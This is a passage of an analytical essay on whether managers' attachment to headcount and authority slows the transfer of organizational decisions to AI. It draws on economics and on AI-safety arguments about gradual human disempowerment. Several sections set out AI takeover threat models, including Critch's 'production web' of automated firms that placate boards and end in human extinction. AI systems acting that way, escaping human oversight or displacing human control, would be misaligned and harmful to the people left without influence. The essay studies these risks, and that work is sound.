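# Do managers' status incentives slow the handing of organizations to AI?

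## The question and what would have to be true

Managers often gain pay, rank and prestige from having more people work under them. AI can do a growing share of those people's work and make some of the decisions that managers used to make, so managers who benefit from a large staff have a reason to resist AI. Whether their resistance would slow the transfer of organizations to AI, and keep people in charge for longer, depends partly on what managers want and how firms work. The question also bears on a debate among AI safety researchers, some of whom think humanity could lose its influence gradually, without any machine seizing it.

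### A department of forty

Suppose the head of finance at a mid-sized company has forty staff, and a vendor offers the company an AI system that could do the work of thirty of them. The system would also make most of the department's decisions, including which invoices to pay and when, which customers get credit, and which budget requests go forward. If each employee costs the company $100,000 a year and the system costs $500,000 a year, replacing those thirty people would save the owner $2.5 million annually.

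Simpler versions of this system are already in use. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organization lists AI agents (software that can take actions by itself) on its organizational or workflow charts. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary "AI employee" in a finance department, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It reads incoming invoices, matches each to a purchase order, and drafts a memo recommending approval, rejection or a hold. It also schedules routine invoices for the next payment run without human involvement, but it cannot release the money until a human manager signs.

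The offer looks worse to the department head than to the owner. The head would lose thirty subordinates and whatever the company grants to someone who runs a department of forty, such as a salary grade, a budget, a place in certain meetings and standing among the other heads. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in groups, distinguishes status, the respect a person has in the eyes of others, from power, which is control over resources that people value. A higher formal post tends to bring both, so a cut in staff can reduce both.

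The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a stronger claim in *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024). He observes that newcomers usually enter a group near the bottom, so a manager can rise in status without a fight by hiring. He therefore expects managers to hire as many people as the budget allows and to avoid firing. This habit is usually called empire building, which means enlarging one's unit beyond the size that serves the organization's owners or purpose. Wentworth defines status as a place in a ranking of who yields to whom, a narrower sense than Magee and Galinsky's, and says he is not very confident in his model.

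The department head gets none of the $2.5 million unless the owner arranges it. She is worse off if she accepts the system, but if she blocks it, the owner is worse off.

### Size and authority

The forty people are the head's headcount, the number employed in her unit at all levels below her. Her span of control is the number who report directly to her. If she has five team leaders who each run a team of seven, her span is five, which is close to the typical American figure. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup survey data in which managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before. The median was only five or six; a minority of very large teams pulls the average up.

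Headcount and span can move in opposite directions. Suppose the thirty lost jobs include those of the team leaders, and the ten people who remain report directly to the head. Her headcount has fallen from forty to ten, but her span has doubled from five to ten. A wider span is therefore not evidence of a bigger empire. Because headcount includes every level, the headcount of the executive above her also falls by thirty.

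Size is also different from authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back when the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims do not clash too badly.

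In their model, the superior learns enough to judge the available projects with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Learning takes effort, so an overloaded superior has a low *E*. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she is uninformed and the subordinate has a proposal, she approves it because she might choose something worse herself. The superior has real authority with probability *E*, the subordinate has it with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and in the remaining cases neither knows enough and no project goes ahead.

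Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, but an AI system can take the subordinate's place in their model. If a department head has time to look into one decision in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the system almost always has the facts (*e* close to 1), the department head signs off on every decision but controls about a tenth of them.

It therefore helps to reserve the word "handover" for the transfer of an organization's decisions, and not only its routine tasks, from people to AI systems. A department can hand over most of its decisions and still keep a human in the loop, meaning a person whose approval or judgment the rules require before a machine's output takes effect. The rules give that person formal authority, but her real authority depends on what she knows and how much time she has.

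### Jobs, posts and decisions

A manager who resists AI may be protecting her subordinates' jobs, her own job, or her say in the department's decisions. People tend to treat these as the same thing because they went together for most of the history of management. The finance department could end up in any of the following arrangements.

| What the company does | Thirty jobs | Head's post | Head's say |
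|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the system down | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Uses it for routine tasks only and cuts thirty staff | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Lets it decide, keeps all forty staff | Kept | Kept | Mostly lost |
| Lets it decide, cuts thirty staff, keeps the head to sign | Lost | Kept | Mostly lost |
| Lets it decide, moves the last ten staff to another department | Lost | Lost | Lost |

In the second arrangement, thirty people lose their jobs, but this is not a handover because the head still makes the decisions. The third is a handover even though nobody loses a job, so you can't tell whether a handover has happened by counting employees.

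Which arrangements the head would accept depends on what she cares about. If her standing rests on having forty people under her, she could happily accept the third arrangement, and might even argue for it as the humane choice. If her pride is in her judgment, she may prefer the second and give up the thirty. If she mainly wants to keep a salary until retirement, she could accept any of the first four. In each case she is defending her position, but only some of these arrangements keep a person in control of anything.

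### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that humans could lose influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. They called this gradual disempowerment, and it is the reason to care about a finance department's decisions beyond their effect on the people in it.

The argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people partly because of laws, votes and consumer choice, and partly because they need human labor and judgment. A government funded by taxes on wages has an interest in keeping people healthy, educated and willing to work. A company has to offer terms that employees will accept. Ministries and armies depend on people to carry out orders, and those people can object, stall or refuse. This dependence pushes institutions to serve human interests even when their leaders aren't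 especially kind.

When AI can do an institution's work, the institution can keep functioning even if people are unhappy with it, so they lose a means of correcting it. This happens if machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another, even if no AI seeks power and no one intends the result. In the finance department, the thirty people who leave include anyone who might have questioned a doubtful payment or threatened to quit over it.

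Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how the thesis extends this across society. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material comes to shape what spreads. In politics, AI ends up running an effective bureaucracy that lacks working means of democratic participation. The drift becomes practically irreversible because people who have lost influence in one domain are less able to defend themselves in the others. Critics of the thesis doubt that humans would lose all influence and expect it to concentrate among shareholders or rulers, though the finance department's staff would lose theirs in either case.

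Institutions need both labor and judgment from people, and the second and third arrangements in the table each weaken that tie in a different way. If a department cuts thirty jobs while its head goes on deciding, it relies less on people's labor. A department that keeps its forty staff and lets the system decide stops relying on people's judgment, although it still has wages to pay and employees to keep. Handover reduces people's influence more directly, but job losses without handover reduce it too.

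Jedlička objects that the thesis includes feedback in only one direction. In the scenarios he examines, each loss of human influence makes the next one easier, and society moves toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects real societies to produce opposing forces, such as political mobilization, lock-in to existing arrangements, and reactance, which is people's resistance when they feel they are losing a freedom. Managers' attachment to headcount would be a more modest addition to that list. It could operate without a political movement or public argument, as long as many department heads didn't want their departments to shrink.

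### Five conditions for a brake

A brake here is anything that delays handover or leaves people with more real authority than they would otherwise have. Managers' status incentives act as a brake only if five things are all true.

Managers must value headcount enough to give up money or other benefits for it. Most people would rather run a large department than a small one if they lose nothing by it, so that preference alone tells us little. Suppose the owner offers the finance head a $200,000 bonus for installing the system. If she turns it down to keep her forty staff, she has a strong staff preference, meaning a willingness to give up some profit or efficiency to have more subordinates. She may be fond of the team and still take the money, in which case her preference was weaker than the bonus. The sacrifice can also be something other than money, such as a promotion that goes to a more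 accommodating colleague.

The manager must also have a say over adoption. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, argue that senior managers decide whether a company adopts AI, how it sets the system up and how deeply it builds the system into daily work, and that they make these decisions in ways that advance their own interests. They say the main conflict over AI is often between levels of the hierarchy, between those who can deploy the technology and those whose work it reorganizes. A department head is in both groups, since she is senior to her forty staff and junior to the chief executive. She can decline a purchase that needs her approval, but if the order comes from above, she can only try to delay or limit adoption by running a slow pilot project, asking for many exceptions or pleading that her department's work is special.

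Her company must then survive the cost of turning the system down, which is $2.5 million a year for as long as the refusal lasts. Such a company is a hold-out, one that keeps people in decisions after its rivals have handed them to AI. If it fails, or if a new owner buys it and installs the system, the head's resistance will have delayed the change only until then.

For managers' status incentives to slow the handover to AI, the employees they keep must still make decisions. Keeping forty employees who only pass along an AI's conclusions delays the payroll savings but not the handover. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 paper on how people use AI models in practice, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. Such a team could win on efficiency while its output drifts away from the values that people working without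 AI would have expressed. The humans on it would still be employed, perhaps in large numbers, but their influence would be shrinking.

Finally, the delay must be long enough to matter, which depends on what people do with it. Suppose the finance head holds out for four years and then retires. If nothing outside the department has changed, the company simply installs a better system than the one she refused. The delay could matter a good deal if legislators used it to settle which decisions a person must make, or if companies learned how to check what such systems do. It would matter less if AI improved so quickly that the ten people the first system could not replace became replaceable too.

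Because all five conditions have to hold, moderate doubts about each add up. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about one time in three. They are not really independent, since a company with no serious rivals can more easily survive managers who hold out, and can also leave them more freedom to do so. Each condition can also hold in some cases and not in others. Managers may have a say in one firm and none in the next, and a person may keep real authority over large payments but lose it over small ones.

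Views on managers and AI differ mainly over which condition fails. People who expect status to keep humans in place think that managers care a lot about headcount and have many ways to protect it. Those who expect owners and competitors to prevail can accept that managers care, but deny that managers make the final decision or that a company that indulges them can survive. A third camp expects managers to keep their titles and much of their staff while AI working under them takes over the decisions.

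## The view that status incentives keep people in place

Economists suspected managers of hiring too many people long before AI could replace any of those people. Oliver Williamson turned the suspicion into a formal model in 1963. He started from a question Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had asked in 1932: if managers control a corporation, why assume they will run it for the shareholders? In *Microanalytic Business History*, a later look back at his own work, Williamson recalls that he dropped this assumption. He supposed instead that managers were often in effective control and maximized their own utility, the economist's measure of how far people get what they want, and that profit was one of the things they wanted.

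### Hiring past the point of profit

The manager in Williamson's model maximizes

*U* = *f*(*S*, *M*, *I*)

subject to a minimum profit. Mujoo (2020), in *Williamson’s Model of Managerial Discretion*, explains the terms. *S* is spending on staff, including the manager's own salary. It belongs in the function because a manager's power and status depend on how many people work under her, and her salary rises with that number. *M* is managerial slack, meaning inessential spending that the firm treats as a cost, such as lavish offices and luxury company cars. *I* is discretionary investment, the money that managers can use as they like once the firm has met its obligations.

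Those obligations limit what the manager can do. Profit, π, is revenue minus production costs and staff spending. After slack comes out of it, the rest has to cover taxes, *T*, and a minimum profit, π₀, that pays shareholders an acceptable dividend. If it falls short, another company may take the firm over or the shareholders may dismiss the top managers. Discretionary investment is whatever remains:

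*I* = π − *M* − π₀ − *T*, where *I* cannot be negative.

To see why the manager hires too many people, set slack to zero and follow the staff budget upward. Extra staff raise profit at first because they help the firm make and sell more. Profit peaks when one more dollar of staff brings in exactly one dollar, and an owner who cares only about profit stops there. The manager doesn't. The profit curve is flat at its top, so the next dollar of staff costs her almost nothing in profit, and she values the staff for their own sake. She stops when

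−dπ/d*S* = (utility of one more dollar of staff) ÷ (utility of one more dollar of discretionary investment).

Both utilities are positive, so the left side must be positive too, which means that profit is already falling when she stops hiring.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a firm that spends *S* million dollars on staff earns 20√*S* million dollars before paying them. An owner would spend $100 million on staff, bring in $200 million and keep $100 million. A manager who values a dollar of staff spending as much as 20 cents of discretionary investment would spend about $156 million, bring in $250 million and report a profit of about $94 million. Her staff budget is about 56% larger than the owner's, but profit is only 6% lower. If shareholders and the tax authorities needed $95 million between them, she could spend only about $150 million on staff, which is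 still $50 million more than the owner would spend.

AI makes this preference more expensive. The extra staff in the example cost the firm little because their work brought in nearly as much as their wages. Once software can do the same work for a fifth of the wage, keeping them costs the firm most of their wages. Williamson's manager would then let some of them go, though fewer than an owner would.

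Williamson later put less weight on the model. He had thought competition was arguably a weak check on managers in industries with one dominant firm or a few large ones. The threat of takeover also had limits. Then he read the business historian Alfred Chandler, who described how large American companies had reorganized into separate divisions, most of them responsible for their own profits, under a head office that monitored them and moved money to the best uses. Williamson came to think that this structure might restrain managers better than regulators or outside investors had. It probably restrains the head of a division more than the head of a finance department, which has no profit of its own for the head office to monitor.

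### A worker or a machine

A simpler calculation applies the same reasoning to a single job. The numbers are an illustration. A worker costs $100,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $20,000, so replacing the worker saves $80,000. The manager personally gains a share β of that saving, through a bonus or a better chance of promotion, and having one more subordinate is worth *v* dollars a year to her. She replaces the worker only if

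β × $80,000 > *v*.

Let *v* be $3,000. If the manager's share is 1%, she gains $800 by replacing the worker but loses $3,000, so she keeps the worker. If her share is 5%, she gains $4,000, which exceeds the $3,000 loss, so she replaces the worker. An owner, who gets the whole $80,000, would also replace the worker. When the manager's share is 1%, the company forgoes $80,000 a year because she avoids a net loss she values at $2,200.

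Cheaper AI would do little to change her mind. If the system were free, the saving would rise to $100,000 and her 1% share would be $1,000, well short of the $3,000 that one subordinate is worth to her. A better system might change her mind, since AI that also brought in new business could be worth much more than the wage it saves. But the total gain would have to exceed $300,000 a year for her share to be worth more than the subordinate.

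The owner's obvious response is to raise β. The $200,000 bonus that the finance head considered earlier is 8% of the $2.5 million her company would save in a year. She would turn it down only if she valued having each of the thirty subordinates at more than about $6,700. The argument that status slows the handover to AI therefore depends on how large *v* is for real managers, which economists have tried to measure.

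An owner could also skip the bonus and order the replacement. He has the formal authority, but he may not know which thirty of the forty jobs the system can do. The head knows more about this than he does, and she has little reason to volunteer it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her better information gives her real authority over staffing, just as it gives a subordinate real authority over projects. Without refusing anything, she can report, perhaps sincerely, that the system handles ordinary invoices well but that most of her department's invoices are unusual.

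The value of a subordinate also depends on what happens in other departments, because status depends partly on rank. A head who cuts thirty of her forty staff while her colleagues keep theirs drops to the bottom of the ranking by headcount. If the chief executive makes every department cut three-quarters of its staff, the ranking stays the same and she has less to resent. Status should therefore slow AI adoption more when departments adopt it one at a time than when the whole company does so at once. Any part of *v* that comes from a pay grade with a fixed headcount threshold would remain even after a company-wide cut, until someone rewrote the grades.

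### Graeber's retinues

The anthropologist David Graeber saw the same motive across whole economies. In a 2013 essay and a 2018 book, he argued that a large share of people have "bullshit jobs", which they secretly believe need not exist. In a June 2018 interview with The Economist, *Bullshit jobs and the yoke of managerial feudalism*, he said such jobs persist because a manager's prestige, and sometimes his salary, depends on how many people work under him. He described executives who take pride in cutting shop-floor staff and then spend part of the savings on office staff with little to do, such as people who design graphics for the executive's reports or write for in-house magazines that nobody reads. He compared these employees to a feudal lord's retinue and called the system managerial feudalism. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson and the economist William Niskanen had made related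 arguments about government offices.

In Graeber's account, as *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) summarizes it, automation freed large numbers of workers from useful labor, and a ruling class made wealthy by finance could afford to employ them as an entourage, whose members then acquired assistants of their own. If companies used the savings from AI in the same way, a firm could automate nearly all its work and still employ many people. They would have incomes and a place in the organization, but it is hard to see how an entourage with nothing to do would influence the firm's decisions.

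His evidence that such jobs are common came largely from two polls. In one, 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, and in the other, 40% of Dutch workers did not find their job meaningful. Soffia and colleagues object that a job can fail to contribute to the world and still be useful to customers or neighbors. They used a large European survey that asked employees how often they had "the feeling of doing useful work". In 2015 only 4.8% of nearly 30,000 employees across the European Union answered "rarely" or "never". The share was about 7% in 2005 and 5.5% in 2010, so it fell over a decade in which Graeber expected it to rise.

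The pattern across occupations also fits Graeber's theory poorly. Among managers and professionals, 2.1% felt their work was useless, compared with 15.2% of laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Cleaners and refuse workers, whose work Graeber considered plainly useful, were more likely to feel it was useless than most office workers were to feel that about theirs. Soffia and colleagues suggest that people feel this way because of bad management and too few chances to use their abilities, whatever the job is worth to society.

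American data support Graeber's theory more strongly. Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, found what he calls robust support for it, and evidence that alienation also matters. The University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* reports that 19% of 1,811 American workers surveyed in 2015 said they rarely or never felt that their work was useful and had a positive impact on society. When Walo compared people whose work was equally routine, independent and well managed, those in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless. Office assistants were 1.6 times as likely, and managers 1.9 times.

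Some of the gap between 4.8% and 19% probably comes from differences in the survey questions. A clerk who pays invoices on time could easily feel useful without feeling that she improves society. The difference between occupations is harder to explain away, because Walo still found it after controlling for working conditions.

Neither result settles whether managers keep staff for status, because the surveys asked workers how they felt about their jobs, not why their bosses employed them. The surplus workers in Williamson's model would mostly describe their work as useful, and they would be right, because they add to what the firm produces, though by less than they cost. Low rates of workers feeling useless are therefore evidence against Graeber's picture of idle retinues, but not against the milder claim. The finance department's invoice clerks also do useful work, but a machine can now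 do it more cheaply. A manager could keep them for her own sake without anyone feeling like a flunky.

### When the person who approves the system stands to lose

In Williamson's account managers want staff, and Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School think that managers also defend their judgment. Their February 2026 working paper, *Selling Self-Disruptive Technologies*, considers technologies that improve an organization's performance but erode the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the role that has to approve them. *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the threats that Narayandas and Zhang distinguish.

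Role compression is the change from deciding to monitoring. The finance head would feel it if she used to weigh each credit request herself and now watched a screen of requests the system had already settled. Control shift means that the right to decide moves to an algorithm or a central analytics team. A procurement manager might delay a tool that plainly cuts costs because it centralizes decisions that gave him influence. Span erosion is a loss of influence over people, budgets or processes, even if the manager's formal position stays the same. In HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, Zhang gives the example of a manager who joins a decision only when the system flags a problem.

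Of the three threats, only span erosion involves headcount. The other two give a manager a reason to oppose the handover itself, and that reason is missing from both Williamson's model and Graeber's account. If many managers feel these two threats, AI could eliminate many jobs and still leave people with more authority than the job losses would suggest.

Narayandas and Zhang also expect managers to resist through symbolic adoption rather than openly, praising the new system but working as before. Narayandas described this attitude to HCAMag as "I will smile, but I will not adopt." He recalled that salespeople refused to enter their data into the first sales automation software because they feared it would expose how they really won deals.

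The paper offers definitions, a proposed mechanism and a remedy, but does not test them against data on what managers approved or blocked. The remedy is to change the manager's role along with the technology, for example by giving her the right to override the system and a credible promise of other work. A company that followed this advice would be trying to stop status incentives from slowing the handover to AI, and the right to override might leave the manager with little more than formal authority.

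Surveys of AI use give the status explanation only faint support. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, asked 2,257 employees of one organization how they used AI and how much they felt it threatened their status or position. Those who felt more threatened were slightly less likely to use AI, used it a little less often and had used it for a shorter time, but none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. Varied work and freedom in how to do it predicted adoption much better.

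The higher ranks in that organization also felt less threat to their status. On a five-point scale, directors averaged 1.84, managers 2.13 and analysts 2.31. This seems to conflict with the idea that people near the top have the most to lose. But Reich and colleagues asked people about AI in their own work. A director can happily use a chatbot to draft her reports and still object to a system that would replace her department, so their survey is at best an indirect test of what Narayandas and Zhang propose.

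At least one case of symbolic adoption is well documented. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) describes a two-year field study of a large telecoms company by Stella Pachidi and colleagues. The company's roughly 100 account managers kept business customers through frequent lunches, sporting events and long personal acquaintance. When data scientists introduced algorithms to find sales opportunities, the account managers said they used them but mostly didn't. The data scientists hid this and declared the system a great success. Senior management believed them, adopted the technology in full and made the account managers redundant.

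These account managers looked after customers, not large staffs, so their case shows little about headcount. It does show a weakness in quiet resistance, which is that employees who pretend to use a system help create a record of its success, whereas open rejection would give their superiors a reason to examine it. The account managers may have gained time, but they gave up the chance to argue that their own methods worked better.

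### Slowness without status

Many people who expect organizations to adopt AI slowly never mention status. The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects its economic effects to arrive gradually. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) begins with cost disease. As some industries become more productive, they can pay higher wages, and industries with slower productivity growth have to raise theirs to keep workers. Those slower industries become more expensive and take up a growing share of the economy. Much of that share already consists of inefficient sectors that depend on government, and Cowen doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. He once told an AI specialist that the way to convince the specialist of this would be to have him sit in on a faculty senate meeting.

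He next argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit becomes how fast regulators can approve them. Other bottlenecks include energy, slow adopters and employees who hate AI. He added "institutional sluggishness" to the list in a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* in July 2025. He also notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, although he expects AI to spread faster.

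Cowen describes inertia in the faculty senate. Its members may also be protecting their rank, but he doesn't claim this, and his argument would hold even if they were all selfless and merely attached to procedure. His argument is also more about economic growth than control. Even if AI added only half a percentage point to annual growth, as he guesses, it could still make most of the decisions in the firms that use it.

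One of Cowen's arguments could work against keeping people in place. He borrows the idea that in some kinds of work the weakest performer sets the level of the whole, and expects that humans will soon be the weakest performers alongside AI. As he says, this slows everything down as long as people stay in the process, but it also gives an owner a good reason to remove them. Drug approval is a firmer obstacle, because a company can't dismiss its regulator.

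Jedlička complains that the disempowerment scenarios leave out opposing forces, but he too is thinking of something other than managers' status, namely collective resistance. His examples range from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI. He admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, but thinks people displaced by AI may organize better because many are highly skilled professionals. He is closer to Cowen on inertia. He writes of sunk costs, routines and early choices that become hard to reverse, and expects AI to spread at different speeds under European, American and Chinese institutions.

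Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt but assume that AI-enhanced security forces could contain it. Such forces would not stop a department head from stalling a pilot project. But he expects AI to create supporters among people whose livelihoods depend on it, and these could well include ambitious managers. He also allows that disempowerment might proceed for a long time, much as those who predict it describe, before any opposition broke out.

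The remedy for slow adoption depends on whether the cause is status or inertia. A company can offset a status motive by raising β, or weaken it by no longer tying pay grades to headcount, but bonuses won't fix incompatible software or speed up a regulator. Inertia tends to fade as vendors fix their products and employees learn to use them, whereas a manager whose rank depends on having forty subordinates has as much reason to resist in the fifth year as in the first. Slow adoption alone is weak evidence for the status view, because inertia would also produce it. Stronger evidence would be that managers who lose rank by shrinking their departments adopt AI more slowly than those who don't, even when the software and the work are the same.

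### Managers who gain when other managers go

Managers' desire for status doesn't always protect existing jobs. A manager who values a large staff opposes cuts to her own, but one who wants many direct reports may be glad to see other managers removed.

If an AI system could assign work, check progress and answer routine questions, the company would no longer need the finance head's five team leaders, who each run a team of seven. Without them, her headcount would fall from forty to thirty-five and her span of control would rise from five to thirty-five. At $3,000 a subordinate, she would lose $15,000 from the smaller headcount. If each additional direct report were worth just $1,000 to her, she would gain $30,000 from the wider span, so she would favor the system even without a bonus.

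She may gain more if the company removes another manager of her rank. If AI takes over most of the head of purchasing's work, the company might abolish that post and put its forty staff under her. That would double her headcount, which is worth $120,000 a year to her on the same assumptions. The head of purchasing values a large staff just as much and will fight the plan. The outcome depends on which of them has more influence with the chief executive, so managers' desire for large staffs doesn't guarantee that the opponent of AI will win.

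The winner now has eighty people and no more time than before, so she is less likely to have the information she needs for any given decision (a lower *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model). If the AI system has that information, her desire for a larger staff has sped up the handover.

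## The view that owners and competition will override managers

People who expect owners and competitors to override managers can accept that managers like a large staff, but they point out that somebody else pays for it. The finance head's company gives up $2.5 million a year so that she can keep her forty people, and its owner, its customers or a new rival may find a way to bypass her.

### Companies, investors and states

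Kulveit and colleagues begin with pressure on individual companies. If AI can make a decision faster and more cheaply than a person, and at least as well, a company that sends every decision to a person is slower and also pays that person's salary. Rivals that let the system act can charge less or respond sooner. The gap can widen as AI improves. If the finance system settles an invoice in a minute but the head takes a day to sign it, a system ten times faster saves almost no extra time while she still has to sign.

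Investors add to the pressure by moving capital toward companies that can grow with AI. These companies can expand by buying more computing power, while companies that rely on people have to recruit and train them. A company that relies on people might keep its sales because its customers are loyal, and still see its share price fall far enough to attract a buyer who would automate its finance department.

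Governments could intervene, but they also have rivals. A state that insists on human judgment in its military and economic decisions risks falling behind one that doesn't, so it has a reason to tolerate or even encourage the handover to AI. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their profits on lobbying and publicity, weakening the rules and attitudes that might have kept people in their roles.

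Kulveit and colleagues describe another motive for automating, which applies even without a rival. Rulers depend on officials, and officials with their own expertise, contacts and followers can become independent centers of power. An AI system would do the work without building a following, so a ruler might prefer it even if it cost just as much. Bureaucratic resistance then becomes a reason to automate. An official who stalls to protect her office may keep it for another year, but she also reminds the ruler why he wanted fewer officials. The finance head could have the same effect on her chief executive after a third slow pilot project. Quiet obstruction is safer for her than open refusal because it is harder to recognize.

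The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and adds a premise he thinks it leaves unstated. People, companies and governments that don't let AI pursue their goals autonomously will lose to those that do, unless they actively coordinate to prevent it, which he expects to be very difficult. He has little faith in rules that require human oversight, because he thinks overseers will know that they understand less than the system and that an employer is likely to replace anyone who slows things down by arguing with the system. Mowshowitz also thinks Cowen misread the paper by assuming that whoever owns an AI system controls it. He expects many owners to choose to let their systems run by themselves.

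### Thirty thousand copies of the chief executive

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the sort of company that human managers might have to compete with. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai relies on filtered reports and can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but the copies could, and the only limit on how many there were would be the number of chips Google gave them. They could review every change to the code and answer every customer's message, then pass what they learned to a central system that directs the whole firm.

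Patel writes that such a firm would have no principal–agent problem among its workers and managers. This problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has conflicting aims of her own. Williamson's manager, who hires more people than profit justifies, is a standard example of the problem. A copied manager would have no salary grade that rises with headcount and no standing among other department heads to protect, though its training might have given it some other aim.

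The copies would also remove the finance head's best defense, that the chief executive is too busy to learn which jobs the system can do. If copies of him read every invoice, his *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model might rise from 0.1 to nearly 1. She could still report that most of her invoices are unusual, but he would know whether that was true.

Copying might also make competition harsher. Patel takes up the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why the best companies don't multiply until they fill the economy. Branwen answers that companies can't reproduce themselves because they consist of people. A company made of software could copy its entire management into a new industry, and a successful way of running a business would spread much faster than it does now.

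Patel is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects the conflict of interest between executives and shareholders to get worse, because the AI executives would know everything about the company while outside shareholders would know about as little as they do today.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which managers hardly resist automation. Several technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and settle quarrels, so they use it to automate most of their own jobs. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind.

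The most automated firms respond to offers fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. They grow into a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or just placating them. The story ends in human extinction, because the firms use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't.

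Williamson's manager would not behave like this, since she would lose the staff she values. But Critch also tells the story with the steps in a different order. In one version, engineers automate their work first and management follows. In another, the banks automate to keep up with the firms, whereas in the original the firms bypass the banks. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives them. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues when someone drops out and that it matters little who takes which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

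If he is right, managers' attachment to headcount affects which companies and departments automate first, and perhaps how soon, but has little effect on where the economy ends up. The restaurant example also suggests an exception. A group does stop if enough of its members want to, and Critch notes that persuading everyone can be easier than diverting one person. If every company in an industry let its department heads keep extra staff, none would fall behind the others as a result. The managers wouldn't have to agree on this, since each would be acting in her own interest. It would last until some company did without the extra staff and grew at the others' expense.

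### Three routes around a manager

An owner can order managers to hand work over to AI, a company that refuses to do so can lose its customers, or a founder can start a company without reluctant managers. These routes depend on competition to very different degrees.

Owners can order managers to hand work to AI even without pressure from competitors. The owner of a monopoly would save the same $2.5 million a year on the finance department as any other owner, but he must know that the system works and want the money more than he wants peace with his managers. In a large public company, the order usually comes from the chief executive, as it did at several companies in 2025 and 2026. He may enjoy presiding over a large staff himself, but losing thirty people out of thousands hardly affects his rank, and if he owns a lot of stock, his share of the saving could be far larger than the department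 head's. Shareholders who find him too indulgent can replace him or sell to a stricter owner.

Losing customers does require competition, and one department's refusal to automate may give rivals little advantage. Suppose the finance head's company has 2,000 employees, sells $500 million a year and earns $25 million in profit. Her refusal costs $2.5 million a year, which is a tenth of the profit but only 0.5% of sales. A rival that automated its own finance department and passed on the whole saving could cut prices by 0.5%, which few customers would notice. If the rival automated three-quarters of all its jobs on the same terms, it would save $125 million and could cut prices by 25%.

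Price competition therefore threatens a company in which most managers resist automation, but it puts little pressure on a single department that resists in an otherwise automated company. That department's manager is in more danger from the owner, who sees a tenth of his profit disappear. Even a company where most managers resist may have some time, since weak firms often survive for years.

Founders can avoid the conflict between owners and managers by designing a new company's work around AI from the beginning. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs describe a company as a network of steps that turn inputs into a product. If AI speeds up a step in the middle, the slower steps after it can limit the gain, so an existing company has to rebuild the whole path. This costs more for companies with many steps that depend on one another, and it takes skilled people away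 from current production.

Chatterji and colleagues are thinking of workflows and know-how, but managers' opposition is another obstacle to rebuilding that a new company avoids. It has no invoice clerks to dismiss, no pay grades tied to headcount and no finance head with forty staff. Its founder may also come to enjoy having subordinates, but only after the company has succeeded without them.

The founder will automate whether or not anyone is competing with him, because he keeps the savings. His company affects the old ones only if it can win their customers or force them to respond, and Chatterji and colleagues give reasons why it might not. Large companies may have better access to computing power and closer relationships with the companies that supply the leading AI models. A founder with an army of AI workers is also easy to imitate, since other founders can get the same workers for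 almost nothing. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the work appeared, although OpenAI did not support it.)

A newcomer that takes just 2% of the market with much lower prices could frighten the owners of other companies into giving an order they have put off for years, telling managers to hand work to AI. If a license or patent keeps competitors out, customers can't switch, but an owner can still give that order.

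### Better firms, informed owners and permissive law

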